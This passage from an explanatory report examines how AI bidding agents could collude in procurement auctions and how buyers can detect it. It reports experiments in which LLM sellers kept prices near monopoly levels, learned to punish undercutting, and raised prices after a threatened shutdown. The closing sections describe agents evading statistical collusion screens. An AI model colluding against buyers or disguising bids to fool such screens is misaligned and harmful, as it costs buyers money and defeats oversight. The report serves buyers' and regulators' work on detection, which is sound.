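| None | $50 | $10 | $50 |
| A and B | $20 | $40 | $20 |
| A and C | $50 | $10 | $50 |
| B and C | $50 | $10 | $50 |
| A, B and C | $0 | $60 | $0 |

The operator gains only when it owns both the best agent and the runner-up. If it owned k of the n agents and every ranking were equally likely, this would happen in k(k − 1) / [n(n − 1)] of auctions. With ten agents, that is 2% if the operator owns two and 22% if it owns five. The true share is probably higher, since agents from one operator are often good at the same kinds of work.

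Common ownership does no harm by itself. If the operator trains each agent only on that agent's own earnings, A and B will keep competing. The buyer loses money if the operator trains them on their joint profit or decides not to enter B.

### Why separate operators find this harder

Suppose instead that A and B have different operators, who form a bidding ring and agree that B will stay out. Under the rule above, B has no reason to break the agreement. A still reports 60, so B would lose if it reported its true value of 50. To win, B would have to report more than 60, and it would then owe 60 dollars for a task worth 50 to it. A small share of A's extra profit is enough to keep B's operator content.

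In a first-price version of the rule, H is the winner's own reported score. If the agents compete and know one another's surpluses, A reports just over 50. The ring gains only if A reports less. For example, a report of 21 would give a profit of 39 dollars, but B can then report 22, win, and make 28 dollars.

*Collusion and the Choice of Auction* (Robinson, 1985) shows that when bidders are buying, cartels are stable in open ascending auctions but not in sealed auctions in which the highest bidder pays its own bid. In an open auction, if bidder B stays in after promising to leave, bidder A can stay in longer. The clock auctions that helped language models bid honestly are also open, so they have the same weakness.

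Marshall and Marx (2006), in *Bidder collusion*, compare first-price and second-price auctions for rings that include only some of the bidders. A ring that can arrange payments among its members before the auction, but can only recommend bids, can stop all but its best member from competing in a second-price auction. It can't do so in a first-price auction, because a member can take the payment and bid anyway. To deter this, the ring must sometimes have one member bid just below the ring's best bid, which gives up some of the profit and leaves a pattern that screening can detect. A ring that controls its members' bids can stop the others from competing in both formats, as long as the members expect to gain by joining.

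An operator that owns A and B controls both bids. In the first-price version, it enters A with a score of 21 and leaves B out, and no second operator can outbid it by reporting 22. The buyer keeps 21 dollars instead of just over 50. A first-price rule therefore gives some protection against agreements between operators but none against common ownership. Unlike a ring, the single operator also doesn't have to get members to admit which of them is best or divide the gains among them.

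Marshall and Marx find that aliases can help the buyer against a ring of separate operators in a first-price auction, because the ring may control what a member bids under its own name but not what it bids through a stand-in. A single operator controls all of its aliases, so they don't help the buyer in this way.

### When extra names help

An operator can also add bidders that don't exist. *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2004) defines false-name bids as bids that one bidder submits under several identities, such as different e-mail addresses.

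With a single task at second price, an operator gains nothing by bidding under false names. If A's operator enters a copy of A that also reports 60, H rises from 50 to 60 and A's profit falls to zero. If the copy reports less than 50, H stays at 50 and A's profit is unchanged.

A bidder can profit from using false names when the buyer auctions several tasks together. In an example from Yokoo and colleagues, one bidder values each of two goods at 7 and the pair at 14, while a rival values only the pair, at 12. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, which extends the second-price idea to bundles, the first bidder wins both goods and pays 12. If it instead uses two names and bids 7 for a different good under each, it still wins both goods but pays 12 − 7 = 5 under each name, or 10 in total.

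The same trick works for sellers. Suppose a buyer needs two tasks done and the pair is worth 120 dollars to it. One operator can do each task for 20 dollars, and a rival offers only the pair, for 50. If the operator bids under one name, it receives 50 dollars. If it bids under two, it receives for each name the rival's price minus the other name's bid, so honest bids of 20 bring in 30 + 30 = 60 dollars. If it bids zero under both names, it receives 50 for each, and the buyer pays 100 dollars for work that the rival would have done for 50.

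Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction for bundles can both resist false names and always choose the most valuable allocation. Researchers have since developed several auctions that resist false names (Iwasaki, Katsuragi and Yokoo, *False-name bidding in first-price combinatorial auctions with incomplete information*). The proof implies that each of these auctions must sometimes allocate the work in a less valuable way.

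The VCG rule itself is safe from this manipulation if each bidder adds less to the total surplus when more rivals are present. This condition holds, for example, for a batch of identical tasks if each additional task costs an agent at least as much as the one before. It fails in the two-task example because neither name can complete the pair without the other.

Some public buyers cancel an auction unless enough bidders take part. *Managing Procurement Auction Failure* (Ma, Marmer and Xu, 2026) cites minimums of two bidders in the Czech Republic, three in China, and three for certain projects in North Carolina. An operator with the only serious agent can meet such a rule by also bidding under other names and reporting a surplus near zero for each, which hardly affects H.

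The two-bid minimum is also expensive when every bidder is honest. Using data on highway maintenance in Texas, Ma and colleagues estimate that auctions with 9 to 12 potential bidders would fail 44% to 51% of the time under this rule, compared with 23% to 26% under a reserve price. The reserve price would also lower expected costs by 2.0 to 3.7% of the engineer's estimate. The study examines whether firms choose to bid, not collusion. Even so, the rule is a poor choice for AI agents because it makes auctions fail so often and is so easy to evade.

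Extra names also help an operator win lotteries. If five agents qualify for a random draw, each has a 20% chance, but an operator that adds four false names holds five of the nine entries and has a 56% chance. In an average-bid auction, an operator can use extra bids to move the average. Where reputation matters, an operator can escape a bad record by bidding under a new name. It can also take risky jobs under names that it is willing to abandon, along with their debts.

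An auction that resists false names can still be vulnerable to rings of separate bidders who collude. Yokoo and colleagues describe a two-good auction where false names don't help and two bidders each gain 2 by bidding honestly. If each hides its interest in the good the other prefers, both pay nothing and each gains 10. Conversely, a fixed-price lottery resists collusion among real bidders but not false names.

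### One bid per operator

A buyer can limit each operator to one bid, which may cover several tasks. This stops operators from splitting bundles, inflating the number of bids and getting extra chances to win by luck. It would not have prevented the buyer's 30-dollar loss when A and B had the same owner, because that operator already wanted to enter only A.

To enforce the rule, the buyer must tie each bid to a legal identity or payment account. This slows down entry, and an operator can still set up a second company. The rule should also let operators choose which agent to enter after they have seen the task. Otherwise an operator might commit one agent to a job that another of its agents does better.

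A less restrictive option is to require operators to declare which bidders they own. The buyer then counts bidders with the same owner as one when it calculates payments. In the two-task example, this lowers the price from 100 dollars to 50. The buyer also learns how many independent rivals each bidder faces. The buyer has to check the declarations and penalise false ones, and it should keep them confidential, because a public list would show operators whom to approach about forming a bidding ring. Ownership records won't show which separate operators share a base model, a problem the next section covers.

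To recover the lost 30 dollars, the buyer needs competition from outside the group. If an independent agent with a surplus of 45 dollars joins the auction, H rises from 20 to 45 and the buyer keeps 25 dollars more, even though the newcomer never wins. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues list encouraging entry as one way a buyer can respond to suspected collusion. But an agent that always loses earns nothing from bidding, so the buyer may have to pay it to take part, and such payments encourage operators to enter extra bidders under false names.

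### Reserve prices from the buyer's own estimates

A reserve price can replace the missing competitor. Under the surplus-based rule, the buyer announces a minimum surplus R, rejects any agent that reports less, and uses R in place of H whenever the runner-up's score is lower than R. With R = 45, A's profit falls from 40 dollars to 15 and the buyer keeps 45. Honest reporting is still best, because no bid affects R. *Collusion in Auctions with Constrained Bids* (Chassang and Ortner, 2019) traces the advice to use stricter reserve prices against bidding rings to early theory, including Graham and Marshall's (1987) work on rings in second-price and open auctions.

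The buyer doesn't know A's surplus. Suppose it is equally likely to be $40, $60 or $80, B stays out, and C's surplus is $20.

| Reserve R | Chance of an award | Buyer keeps on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $20 |
| $40 | 100% | $40 |
| $60 | 67% | $40 |
| $80 | 33% | $26.67 |

A reserve of 40 dollars doubles what the buyer keeps and leaves no tasks undone. A reserve of 60 gives the buyer no more, but leaves a third of the tasks undone. These figures assume that the buyer walks away when nobody meets the reserve. If operators expect the buyer to hold another auction with a lower reserve, they can wait for it.

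The buyer should base the estimate on test tasks, token prices or the cost of doing the work with its own agent. Past winning bids are unreliable in a market where one operator has been keeping agents out of the bidding, because they already reflect the reduced competition.

Even a careful estimate can be too strict as a limit on bids. In the Texas auctions with 9 to 12 potential bidders, between 13% and 44% of winning bids were above the engineer's estimate. The state didn't enforce the estimate as a limit, and Ma and colleagues calculate that doing so would have ruled out 71% of the possible costs. One likely reason the estimates were too strict is that officials had to finish them months before the bids came in. Prices for AI work can change faster than road repair prices, so a buyer of AI work would have to update its reserves often.

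### What to keep secret

Marshall and Marx advise buyers who fear collusion to use first-price auctions, withhold the results where possible and keep a private record of every bid. If a ring of colluding bidders learns who won, it can fine a member that broke the agreement. The ring can then suppress the bids of all but its best member, even in a first-price auction. If the ring doesn't learn who won, a losing member can't tell whether it was beaten by an outsider or a partner.

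Secrecy can weaken competition among agents that learn from experience. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that simple learning agents bid more competitively in first-price auctions when they saw the winning bid. A buyer could publish the winning price without the winner's name, which would give those agents the information they need to learn while making it harder for a ring to identify a cheat. Withholding information doesn't hinder an operator that owns several bidders, since it always knows what its own agents did.

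### Collusion-proof payments

A buyer could also make its total payment independent of the bids, so that bidders gain nothing by manipulating them. *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) shows how to do this with two suppliers. Suppose each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and the work is worth more than $200 to the buyer. In a second-price auction, the buyer pays $66.67 on average if the suppliers compete and $100 if they collude.

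Under the alternative, the buyer always pays 66.67 dollars to the supplier with the higher bid, and that supplier pays the other one its bid to do the job. A supplier with a cost of θ does best by bidding 50 + θ/3. If the costs are 30 and 60 dollars, the bids are 60 and 70. The cheaper supplier does the work, receives 60 and makes a profit of 30. The other receives 66.67 from the buyer, pays out 60 and keeps 6.67. Their combined profit is 66.67 minus the cost of the work, which is already as high as it can be because the cheaper supplier does the job.

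If the costs are 80 and 90 dollars, however, the bids are 76.67 and 80, and both suppliers lose money. Che and Kim assume that bidders sign up before they can collude, are risk-neutral and can pay what they owe. They also assume everyone knows how likely different costs are. If only some of the bidders collude, the buyer has to identify at least two of them and make those two bear the risk of its payments to everyone else. The two-supplier version also requires the suppliers' costs to be unrelated, which is doubtful for agents on the same base model. If costs are related, the method generally works only with three or more agents.

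The assumption about timing fails when one operator owns both suppliers, because the operator can coordinate them before signing up. It would refuse whenever both costs were above 66.67 dollars, which happens one time in nine. The scheme then amounts to a fixed offer of 66.67 dollars, much like a reserve price. The buyer can still benefit. For example, if the work is worth 210 dollars, the buyer expects to keep about 127 dollars, compared with 110 if it always pays 100.

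### How a price floor weakened Japanese cartels

Rings of separate firms often rely on the threat of a price war, so a minimum price can weaken them by limiting how far prices can fall. Suppose two firms, each with a cost of 70 dollars, share contracts equally at a price of 100. Each makes 15 dollars per auction on average. A firm that undercuts the other makes almost 30 once, but if the other then bids down to 70 for good, the cheat earns nothing in later auctions. With d as the weight on the next auction's income, as before, cheating doesn't pay when

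15 × d / (1 − d) ≥ 15,

so the ring holds if d is at least 0.5. With a floor of 80 dollars, each firm still makes 5 per auction during the price war. The cheat now loses only 10 in each later auction, and d has to be at least 0.6. For firms with d = 0.55, the floor breaks the ring, and the price falls from 100 dollars to 80.

Chassang and Ortner tested this idea on 10,533 first-price auctions for public works in 14 Japanese cities between 2007 and 2016. The auctions saved the cities only 7.5% compared with paying the reserve price. Savings that small could be due to collusion or to very accurate reserve prices. During the period, six cities introduced minimum prices to guard against bids too low to pay for good work.

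Winning bids above 80% of the reserve price fell by about 2 percentage points of that price, compared with similar cities that didn't change their rules at the same time. Competition can't easily explain this, because a low floor gives competing firms no reason to lower their higher bids. The drop also came mainly from firms that won often. If the floor had attracted new competitors for some other reason, winning bids should have fallen for all firms. The average across all winning bids fell by 1.5 points, but this drop was not statistically significant, so the evidence that floors weakened cartels is stronger than the evidence that they saved the cities money.

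Chassang and Ortner recommend setting the price floor at the bottom of the range of past winning bids, where it should do no harm if firms are already competing. It shouldn't depend on the current bids, because a ring could then lower it by bidding low. In simulations based on one of the cities, the effect on the average price ranged from an 11% fall to an 11% rise, and high floors tended to raise it. A buyer of AI work also has to lower the floor as models get cheaper, or the floor will keep out efficient newcomers. A floor doesn't help against an operator that owns all the colluding agents, because that operator doesn't need the threat of a price war to keep them colluding.

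## Whether separate agents built on the same model keep prices up

Two agents may run on the same base model even if their operators have never been in contact. Such agents could still keep prices up, either because each expects the other to punish a low bid or because they reason alike.

### Punishing low bids and thinking alike

Suppose two agents can each do a job for 70 dollars, and both keep asking for 100. They might do this because each expects that asking for less would start a price war, as in the earlier example of two firms in a cartel. Or they might do it because the model they share tends to pick that number. In that case, if one asked for 95, the other would keep asking for 100 and lose every job.

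Economists count only the first pattern as collusion. Tran and Yu (2026) explain in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that a cartel holds only if the others punish a member that cheats. The buyer pays 100 dollars in both cases. In the first, if a newcomer asks for 95, the others may ask for 70 until it gives up or joins them. In the second, undercutting is profitable, so a newcomer or an agent that experiments will bring the price down.

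Agents that reason alike can also raise the price a buyer pays, even when their bids are not too high on average. Suppose two agents each have a cost that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 dollars, each bids its cost, and the buyer pays the lowest bid. The buyer pays an average of 33.33 dollars if the costs are independent and 50 dollars if they are always identical. Each agent's bids average 50 dollars in both cases, but when the costs are identical, one agent is never cheap when the other is expensive.

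This result depends on the payment rule. A buyer that pays the second-lowest bid would pay an average of 66.67 dollars with two independent agents and 50 with two identical ones, so similarity would save it money. With three agents, similarity doesn't change the average price, and with four it raises the average from 40 dollars to 50.

### How alike two agents on one model are

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, looked for this similarity in language models. They created 60 agents by giving each of 20 models from 19 developers three different prompts, as three operators might. The agents bid to buy simulated orders in first-price auctions, with 200 rounds at each of five sampling temperatures (the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's output).

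Every agent saw the same six facts about an order, such as its size and urgency, so their bids were bound to agree somewhat. To remove this agreement, the researchers predicted each agent's bids from the six facts, their squares and their combinations, then subtracted the predictions from the actual bids. They then measured how closely the remainders moved together, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement.

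At a temperature of 0.3, the 60 pairs of agents that shared a model had an average correlation of +0.053 (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078). The 1,710 pairs on different models averaged +0.0001. The result varied by developer, from +0.17 to −0.05, so not every model shows the effect. When the researchers controlled for only two of the six facts, the averages rose to +0.110 for pairs that shared a model and +0.023 for pairs that didn't. A buyer that records few details of its tasks will therefore think agents are more alike than they are.

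| Temperature | Correlation, same model | Correlation, different models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | +0.070 | +0.006 |
| 0.3 | +0.053 | +0.0001 |
| 0.6 | +0.009 | +0.002 |
| 1.0 | −0.008 | +0.001 |
| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.001 |

The link between agents on the same model weakens as temperature rises, and the trend is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). However, the only individual figure clearly above zero is the same-model one at a temperature of 0.3, and many operators won't use a temperature that low. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports a later experiment in which all four providers had a default of 1.0 and GPT-5 models accepted no other value. Xu and colleagues found no link at that setting.

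Even at 0.3, the effect on the price is small. Suppose that, on tasks of a given kind, two agents' asks follow a bell curve around 50 dollars with a standard deviation of 10. If their correlation is ρ, the lowest ask averages

50 − 10 × √((1 − ρ) / π).

This is $44.36 for independent agents, $44.51 for agents with a correlation of 0.053, and $50 for identical agents. A second bidder on the same model therefore saves the buyer about 97% as much as one on a different model would.

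*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) shows in theory how a small shared tendency to price high could grow. Two sellers get their prices from the same model, which has some bias towards high prices, and retraining changes this bias over time. If the model's outputs follow the bias loosely, competitive pricing prevails in the long run, but above a critical level of consistency, high prices can last. Operators that configure a model for reproducible answers, for example with a low temperature, move it towards that level.

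Agents in a task auction also have to forecast their chances of success, and the bidding experiment left out any similarity in those forecasts. Xu and colleagues cite work by Spiro in which the forecasting errors of three independently developed models correlated at 0.77 to 0.78. They suggest that forecasts converge because there is a right answer to approach, while a bid has none. Three rival models likewise made the same prediction on 87% of the software tasks described earlier, and most of those shared predictions were wrong. If every bidder underrates its chances on a task, all their break-even prices rise, and hiring from several providers won't prevent it.

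*Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) models a related problem, in which firms use predictions about their customers to set individual prices. In the model, consumers are worse off when the firms' predictions are more correlated. When consumers are very sensitive to price, firms even have a reason to accept less accurate predictions if doing so helps them coordinate.

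### Why one bidder's record can't reveal it

Xu and colleagues prove that an auditor can't detect the kind of similarity they describe by checking separately whether each agent's bids look competitive. In the example with bids between 0 and 100 dollars, agent A's bids are random draws from that range whether or not agent B's bids match them. A's record has the same statistical properties in both cases, so any test that uses only that record will flag A equally often in both. A test that wrongly flags 5% of independent bidders will also flag only 5% of perfectly matched ones, however many bids it uses.

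The proof requires the shared part of the bids to be new in every auction. If it carries over from one auction to the next, A's successive bids become related, and a test of A alone can detect this. The proof also doesn't cover agents that ask for too much. An auditor who knew that the job in the first example cost 70 dollars could see from one agent's record that 100 dollars was high.

Comparing two agents' bids reveals the match, but lawful bidders can also bid very similarly. Xu and colleagues measured this on Ethereum, a blockchain on which firms called builders compete in auctions to have their block of transactions added next. The data cover 24 days and 77,684 bids from 39 builders. After removing the variation that public information could explain, the researchers asked how high a test's correlation threshold would have to be to flag no more than 5% of the pairs with no known connection.

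The threshold was 0.81 after they excluded pairs known to share an operator, and 0.50 after they also excluded pairs that submitted bids at the same moments. The 0.50 may be too low, because some pairs that bid at the same moments could be real competitors. Longer records help little, since using about thirty times as many rounds for a fixed set of 55 pairs lowered the corresponding threshold only from 0.910 to 0.893. The 0.053 from the language-model experiment is far below these thresholds and would go undetected.

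Bidders that stay under the threshold can still noticeably reduce sellers' revenue. Xu and colleagues calculate that sellers would lose 4.6% of their revenue to five builders whose bids correlated at 0.50, and about 0.5% to two such builders.

### Counting independent bidders

Some of the most closely matched bids were lawful. Bids from five pairs of bidding names had correlations of up to 0.992, and each pair belonged to a single operator. Xu and colleagues know of no behavioural statistic that separates such pairs from conspirators, so they propose that regulators count a market's independent decision-makers instead of trying to prove a conspiracy.

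The Herfindahl index measures concentration by adding up the squares of the bidders' shares. If all shares are equal, it is 1 divided by the number of bidders. Treating each of 40 names as a separate bidder gave 0.0655, about what 15 equal bidders would give. Grouping names by known operator gave 0.2277, or about four equal bidders. Adding groups inferred from similar bids raised the index to 0.2782. The inferred groups are less reliable than the known ones, because at one setting the method split an operator's five names and merged two separate operators. The counts come from a single day.

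For a buyer of AI work, this is a good argument for counting bidders by operator, but a poor one for counting them by base model. One operator can make every decision for bidders listed under two names. In the language-model experiment, two operators using the same model shared very little, so a buyer that treated them as one bidder would lose a real competitor.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that only an argument connects the two halves of their paper. The first half shows that a shared model can make bids slightly similar. The second shows that some bids in a real auction among Ethereum builders, who don't run language models, are very similar for other reasons. Neither half shows that a shared model has raised prices in a real market.

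### Markets that mix models

If sharing a model keeps prices up, sellers on different models should compete harder. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* with five sellers and five buyers, all language models. In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asks, and the market matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. Each unit cost a seller 80 dollars and was worth 100 to a buyer, so the researchers took 90 as the competitive price. Each session had 30 rounds.

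| Sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Five on GPT-4.1 | $91.44 | $603 |
| Three on GPT-4.1, two on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $89.37 | $638 |
| Five on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $88.63 | $536 |

The mixed group's average price was between those of the other two groups, and the mixed group earned the most, but the confidence intervals overlap so widely that none of these differences is reliable. The sellers could also message one another, so high prices here may reflect open agreement. The operator's instructions had a larger effect than the mix of models. When the chief executive sent a message threatening to shut down GPT-4.1 sellers with poor margins, their average trade price rose from $90.52 to $96.26.

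Most other evidence comes from pricing games, in which sellers post prices for similar products and a seller that charges slightly more loses some, but not all, of its customers. Keppo, Li and colleagues ran such games in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), ten times in each of ten conditions, mostly with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Two identical sellers that valued future profit kept prices 22% above the competitive level. The researchers then made the sellers differ in one respect at a time.

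| Difference between the two sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| One is a smaller model (14 billion parameters) | 21% |
| One cares only about current profit | 10% |
| One can't see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One is a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One is a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |

In a smaller check with GPT-5-mini, prices stayed 57% above the competitive level when both sellers were patient and 36% above it when only one was. The goals and information that operators gave their agents therefore mattered a lot, even though the model was the same. None of the conditions paired language models from different providers.

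Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion weakens with more sellers. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. However, all three percentages use the competitive price for two sellers, about 1.47 dollars, and that price should fall as more sellers compete. Lee puts the competitive price for four sellers in a market with the same settings at 1.33 dollars, and the four sellers' average price of 1.63 was 23% above that. Adding identical sellers may therefore protect buyers less than the reported percentages suggest.

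Lee's own experiment is the most direct test of mixing models from different providers. Four sellers, running the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek with as little reasoning as possible, set prices for 200 periods without communicating. Lee tested 11 combinations of models and ran each 20 times. The collusion index in the table is 0 when sellers earn competitive profits and 1 when they earn monopoly profits.

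| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average of those models on their own |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | – |
| Gemini | 0.72 | – |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | – |
| GPT | −0.15 | – |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

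Mixed markets averaged 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, but chance could easily produce that difference (p = 0.38). Only the market with all four models was clearly less collusive than its models were on their own, and its customers were nearly as well off as under full competition. Diversity may not be the only reason, because the GPT sellers never settled on a price and few markets that included them did. Lee did not test a market with three models that excluded GPT, which would have separated the two explanations.

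A low index isn't always good for buyers either. Sellers in the GPT-only markets earned little because their prices mostly drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

The opening prices show most clearly how a shared model can matter. All 220 Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05. In four of the 20 Gemini-only markets, the price never changed from 3.00. These sellers also shared a prompt, unlike the agents that Xu and colleagues tested, so sellers whose operators write their own prompts might not open at the same price.

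*Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which two sellers choose quantities instead of prices. Three pairs of sellers shared a model, and three used models from different providers. According to Lee's summary, the mixed pairs colluded about as much as the same-model pairs, which is in line with Lee's overall average.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, trace the difference to how operators deploy a model. Their main market is more like a task auction, because the seller with the lowest price gets every customer. Some agents read the full history, including rivals' prices, and named one price per period. These could keep prices high when they played against copies of themselves. Other agents received only a summary and gave a probability for each possible price every 25 or 50 periods. These moved towards competitive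 prices when they played against copies of themselves. An agent that bids on one task at a time and can read past results is closer to the first kind.

### Testing whether agents punish a price cut

High prices don't show whether sellers would punish a rival for undercutting them. The simple Q-learning agents that bid low in first-price auctions, for example, had no memory, so they couldn't punish anyone. Tran and Yu therefore copy a running market, force one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one period, and compare its rival's next moves with those in the original. Both versions use the same random numbers as far as the software allows, so any later difference comes mainly from the cut.

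If both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that fully matches the cut also charges 1.63 in the next period. Even without collusion, a seller that maximizes only its current profit would match 29% to 44% of the cut. The rival's response counts as punishment only if it is larger than that and the seller that cut its price ends up worse off for having done so.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, rewarding it for profit against different opponents. When it trained against copies of itself, it learned to charge a fixed amount above cost, close to the competitive price, whatever its rival charged. When it trained against a program that copied its last price, it learned to keep its price high, because the program would match any cut. Two copies of this second agent, set against each other, each charged about twice their cost and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit.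 But neither reacted when the other cut its price, so either could have earned more by cutting its own.

A third version trained against a program that often undercut it, and learned to match the cuts. Two copies of this agent also charged about twice their cost and earned almost the same profit as the previous pair. But each copy fully matched a 10% cut by the other, and the seller that cut first lost money. An observer could not have told the two pairs apart from prices and profits alone.

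This punishment was weak and uncommon. Price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, and only four of the nine training runs produced a pair of agents that charged high prices and made a 10% cut unprofitable. No agent learned by itself to start the costly price war that would have deterred the cheating program, apparently because the models almost never tried one.

Among nine pricing agents that relied on prompts instead of this training, only GPT-5.2 punished a price cut, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Other models also wrote about price wars but didn't start them. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models in markets with two or three sellers on the same model, and likewise concludes that monitoring an agent's written reasoning isn't enough to rule out collusion.

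Tran and Yu also question earlier evidence of punishment. Fish and colleagues had found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in gpt-oss-20b when they told it to care only about the current period, which gave it no reason to punish a rival.

Lee recorded what happened when one seller undercut another, without forcing any price cuts. After the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers responded with a cut of their own 22% of the time and Claude sellers 18%. These two models had the most collusive markets, but their sellers seldom retaliated. Prices stayed high largely because the sellers had stopped adjusting them.

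Agents can learn to punish in auctions too. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, trained agents to bid on behalf of four power plants in 18 simulated markets, then examined three markets that looked suspicious. In two of them, when one agent started to maximise its immediate profit, others lowered their bids for a while and then raised them again, which made the change unprofitable. In the third, no agent reacted, and grid bottlenecks were a more likely reason for the high prices. The agents were reinforcement learners, not language models, so agents can learn to punish without sharing a language model.

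### What a shared provider explains

None of these experiments had agents bid for tasks that they might fail. Xu and colleagues, Agrawal and colleagues, and Seredyński and Tsaousoglou studied other kinds of auctions, and the rest of the evidence on high prices comes from games in which sellers choose prices or quantities. Undercutting can be much less profitable in those games than in a task auction. In Lee's market, a seller that cut its price from the monopoly level to 1.50 would earn about 70% more. In a task auction where four agents with costs of $70 per job share the jobs equally at a price of $100, an agent that bid $99 would win every job and earn almost four times as much.

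Matching a rival's cuts, as some of Tran and Yu's agents did, would therefore be a weak threat in a task auction. Suppose only two such agents share the work, each earning 15 dollars per auction on average. If one asks for 99 dollars, it earns 29 once. If the other then matches it and they share the work at 99, each earns 14.50 from then on. Undercutting gains 14 dollars at first and loses 50 cents in every later auction. With d as the weight on the next auction's income, it pays unless

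0.5 × d / (1 − d) ≥ 14,

which requires d to be at least 0.966. Agents with less patient operators would need a harsher punishment to keep the price at 100.

Sharing a model can explain why two agents open at the same price or misjudge the same task, although different models also make many of the same mistakes. It doesn't determine whether prices stay high. Copies of one model competed in some experiments and charged near-monopoly prices in others, depending on what information they saw, what goals their operators gave them and which agents they had trained against. Sellers using different models could keep prices just as high. A buyer who learns that two bidders use the same model still knows very little about whether they collude until it sees how one responds when the other undercuts it.

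## Screening bid records for signs of collusion

A buyer can look for coordination by searching its past auctions for patterns that independent bidders would seldom produce. Economists call the statistical tests for these patterns screens. Researchers built most screens to detect collusion among construction firms and dairies, whose costs differ from firm to firm. AI agents often share a base model and pay the same token prices, so they may produce patterns that would be suspicious among construction firms even when they aren't colluding.

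### What to record

Screens need the losing bids, and buyers don't always keep them. Economists at Switzerland's competition authority, COMCO, wanted to screen about 400 road contracts in one canton, but the procurement office could supply the losing bids for only 282, as Imhof, Karagök and Rutz (2017) report in *Screening for Bid-rigging*. A buyer of AI work should log the following for every auction:

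- every bid, including the losing ones, with its price, stated chance of success and time of submission
- the agents that could have bid but didn't
- each agent's operator, payment account, base model, model version and token price
- the task's description, value and reserve price, and what bidders could see of earlier results
- the award, the result of the check, the payment and the tokens the winner used

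It is useful to record which agents did not bid, because an operator that holds back its second-best agent leaves no unusual bid in the record. Submission times can reveal bidders that share infrastructure.

If bid records leave out model versions and token prices, the buyer could mistake a change of model or token price for the end of a cartel. A workshop summary from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises on competition policy, lists a sudden fall in prices as a sign that a cartel has collapsed, but a provider that halves its token price will cause the same fall.

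### Bids that are too close together

The best-known screen measures the spread of bids in an auction using the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the bids divided by their mean. Bids of $100, $101, $102 and $103 have a CV of 1.3%, while bids of $80, $95, $104 and $121 have a CV of 17%. Once a ring has chosen its winner, the other members no longer base their bids on their own costs. Their bids tend to bunch together, which lowers the CV, because no member wants to look overpriced to the buyer.

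The ring also leaves a gap between the chosen winner and the rest, to make sure the right firm wins. Witnesses in Swiss cases described a gap of 3% to 5%. Imhof, Karagök and Rutz measure it with

relative distance = (second-lowest bid − lowest bid) / standard deviation of the losing bids.

| Bids | CV | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 101, 102, 103 | 1.3% | 1.0 |
| 80, 95, 104, 121 | 17% | 1.1 |
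| 100, 104, 105, 106 | 2.5% | 4.0 |
| 100, 108, 117, 125 | 9.6% | 0.9 |

The third row shows the typical pattern of a rigged tender. Huber and Imhof (2019), in *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels*, compared 299 tenders that four Swiss construction cartels had rigged with 285 competitive ones held after the cartels ended. The CV averaged 3.4% in the rigged tenders and 8.1% in the competitive ones, and the relative distance averaged 2.69 and 0.83, respectively. But the two groups overlapped, with some competitive tenders having a CV as low as 1.5% and some rigged ones almost 14%.

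Honest AI agents can easily produce the first row of the table. Suppose four agents run on the same base model, each has an 80% chance of success, and each owes 100 dollars if it fails. Their costs are 60, 60.80, 61.60 and 62.40 dollars. Under the break-even formula described earlier, they bid exactly 100, 101, 102 and 103 dollars. Builders' bids are normally more spread out because builders differ in workload, machinery and distance from the site, while copies of one model have far fewer such differences.

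The gap doesn't reliably show that these agents are honest either. If four honest bids are drawn independently and uniformly from a narrow range, the relative distance is above 1 in about 43% of auctions. A buyer should therefore compare each group of agents with similar groups. A CV of 1.3% is much more surprising among four agents built on different base models than among four copies of the same model.

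An operator that knows the screen can avoid it at no cost in a first-price auction, because losing bids don't affect the price. In the fourth row, the ring still wins at 100 dollars, but its losing bids are spread out enough to raise the CV to 9.6% and bring the relative distance below 1. An agent whose training penalises it for triggering the screen could learn to bid this way. Evasion costs more under a second-price rule, because the second-lowest bid sets the price and moving it closer to the winning bid lowers the ring's profit.

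### Combining the measures with machine learning

Huber and Imhof trained models on several measures of the bids, including the two above. The models correctly classified 84% of tenders outside the training data. Removing the two strongest measures hardly reduced accuracy, because others contained much of the same information. An operator that disguises its bids on only one measure may therefore still be detected through another.

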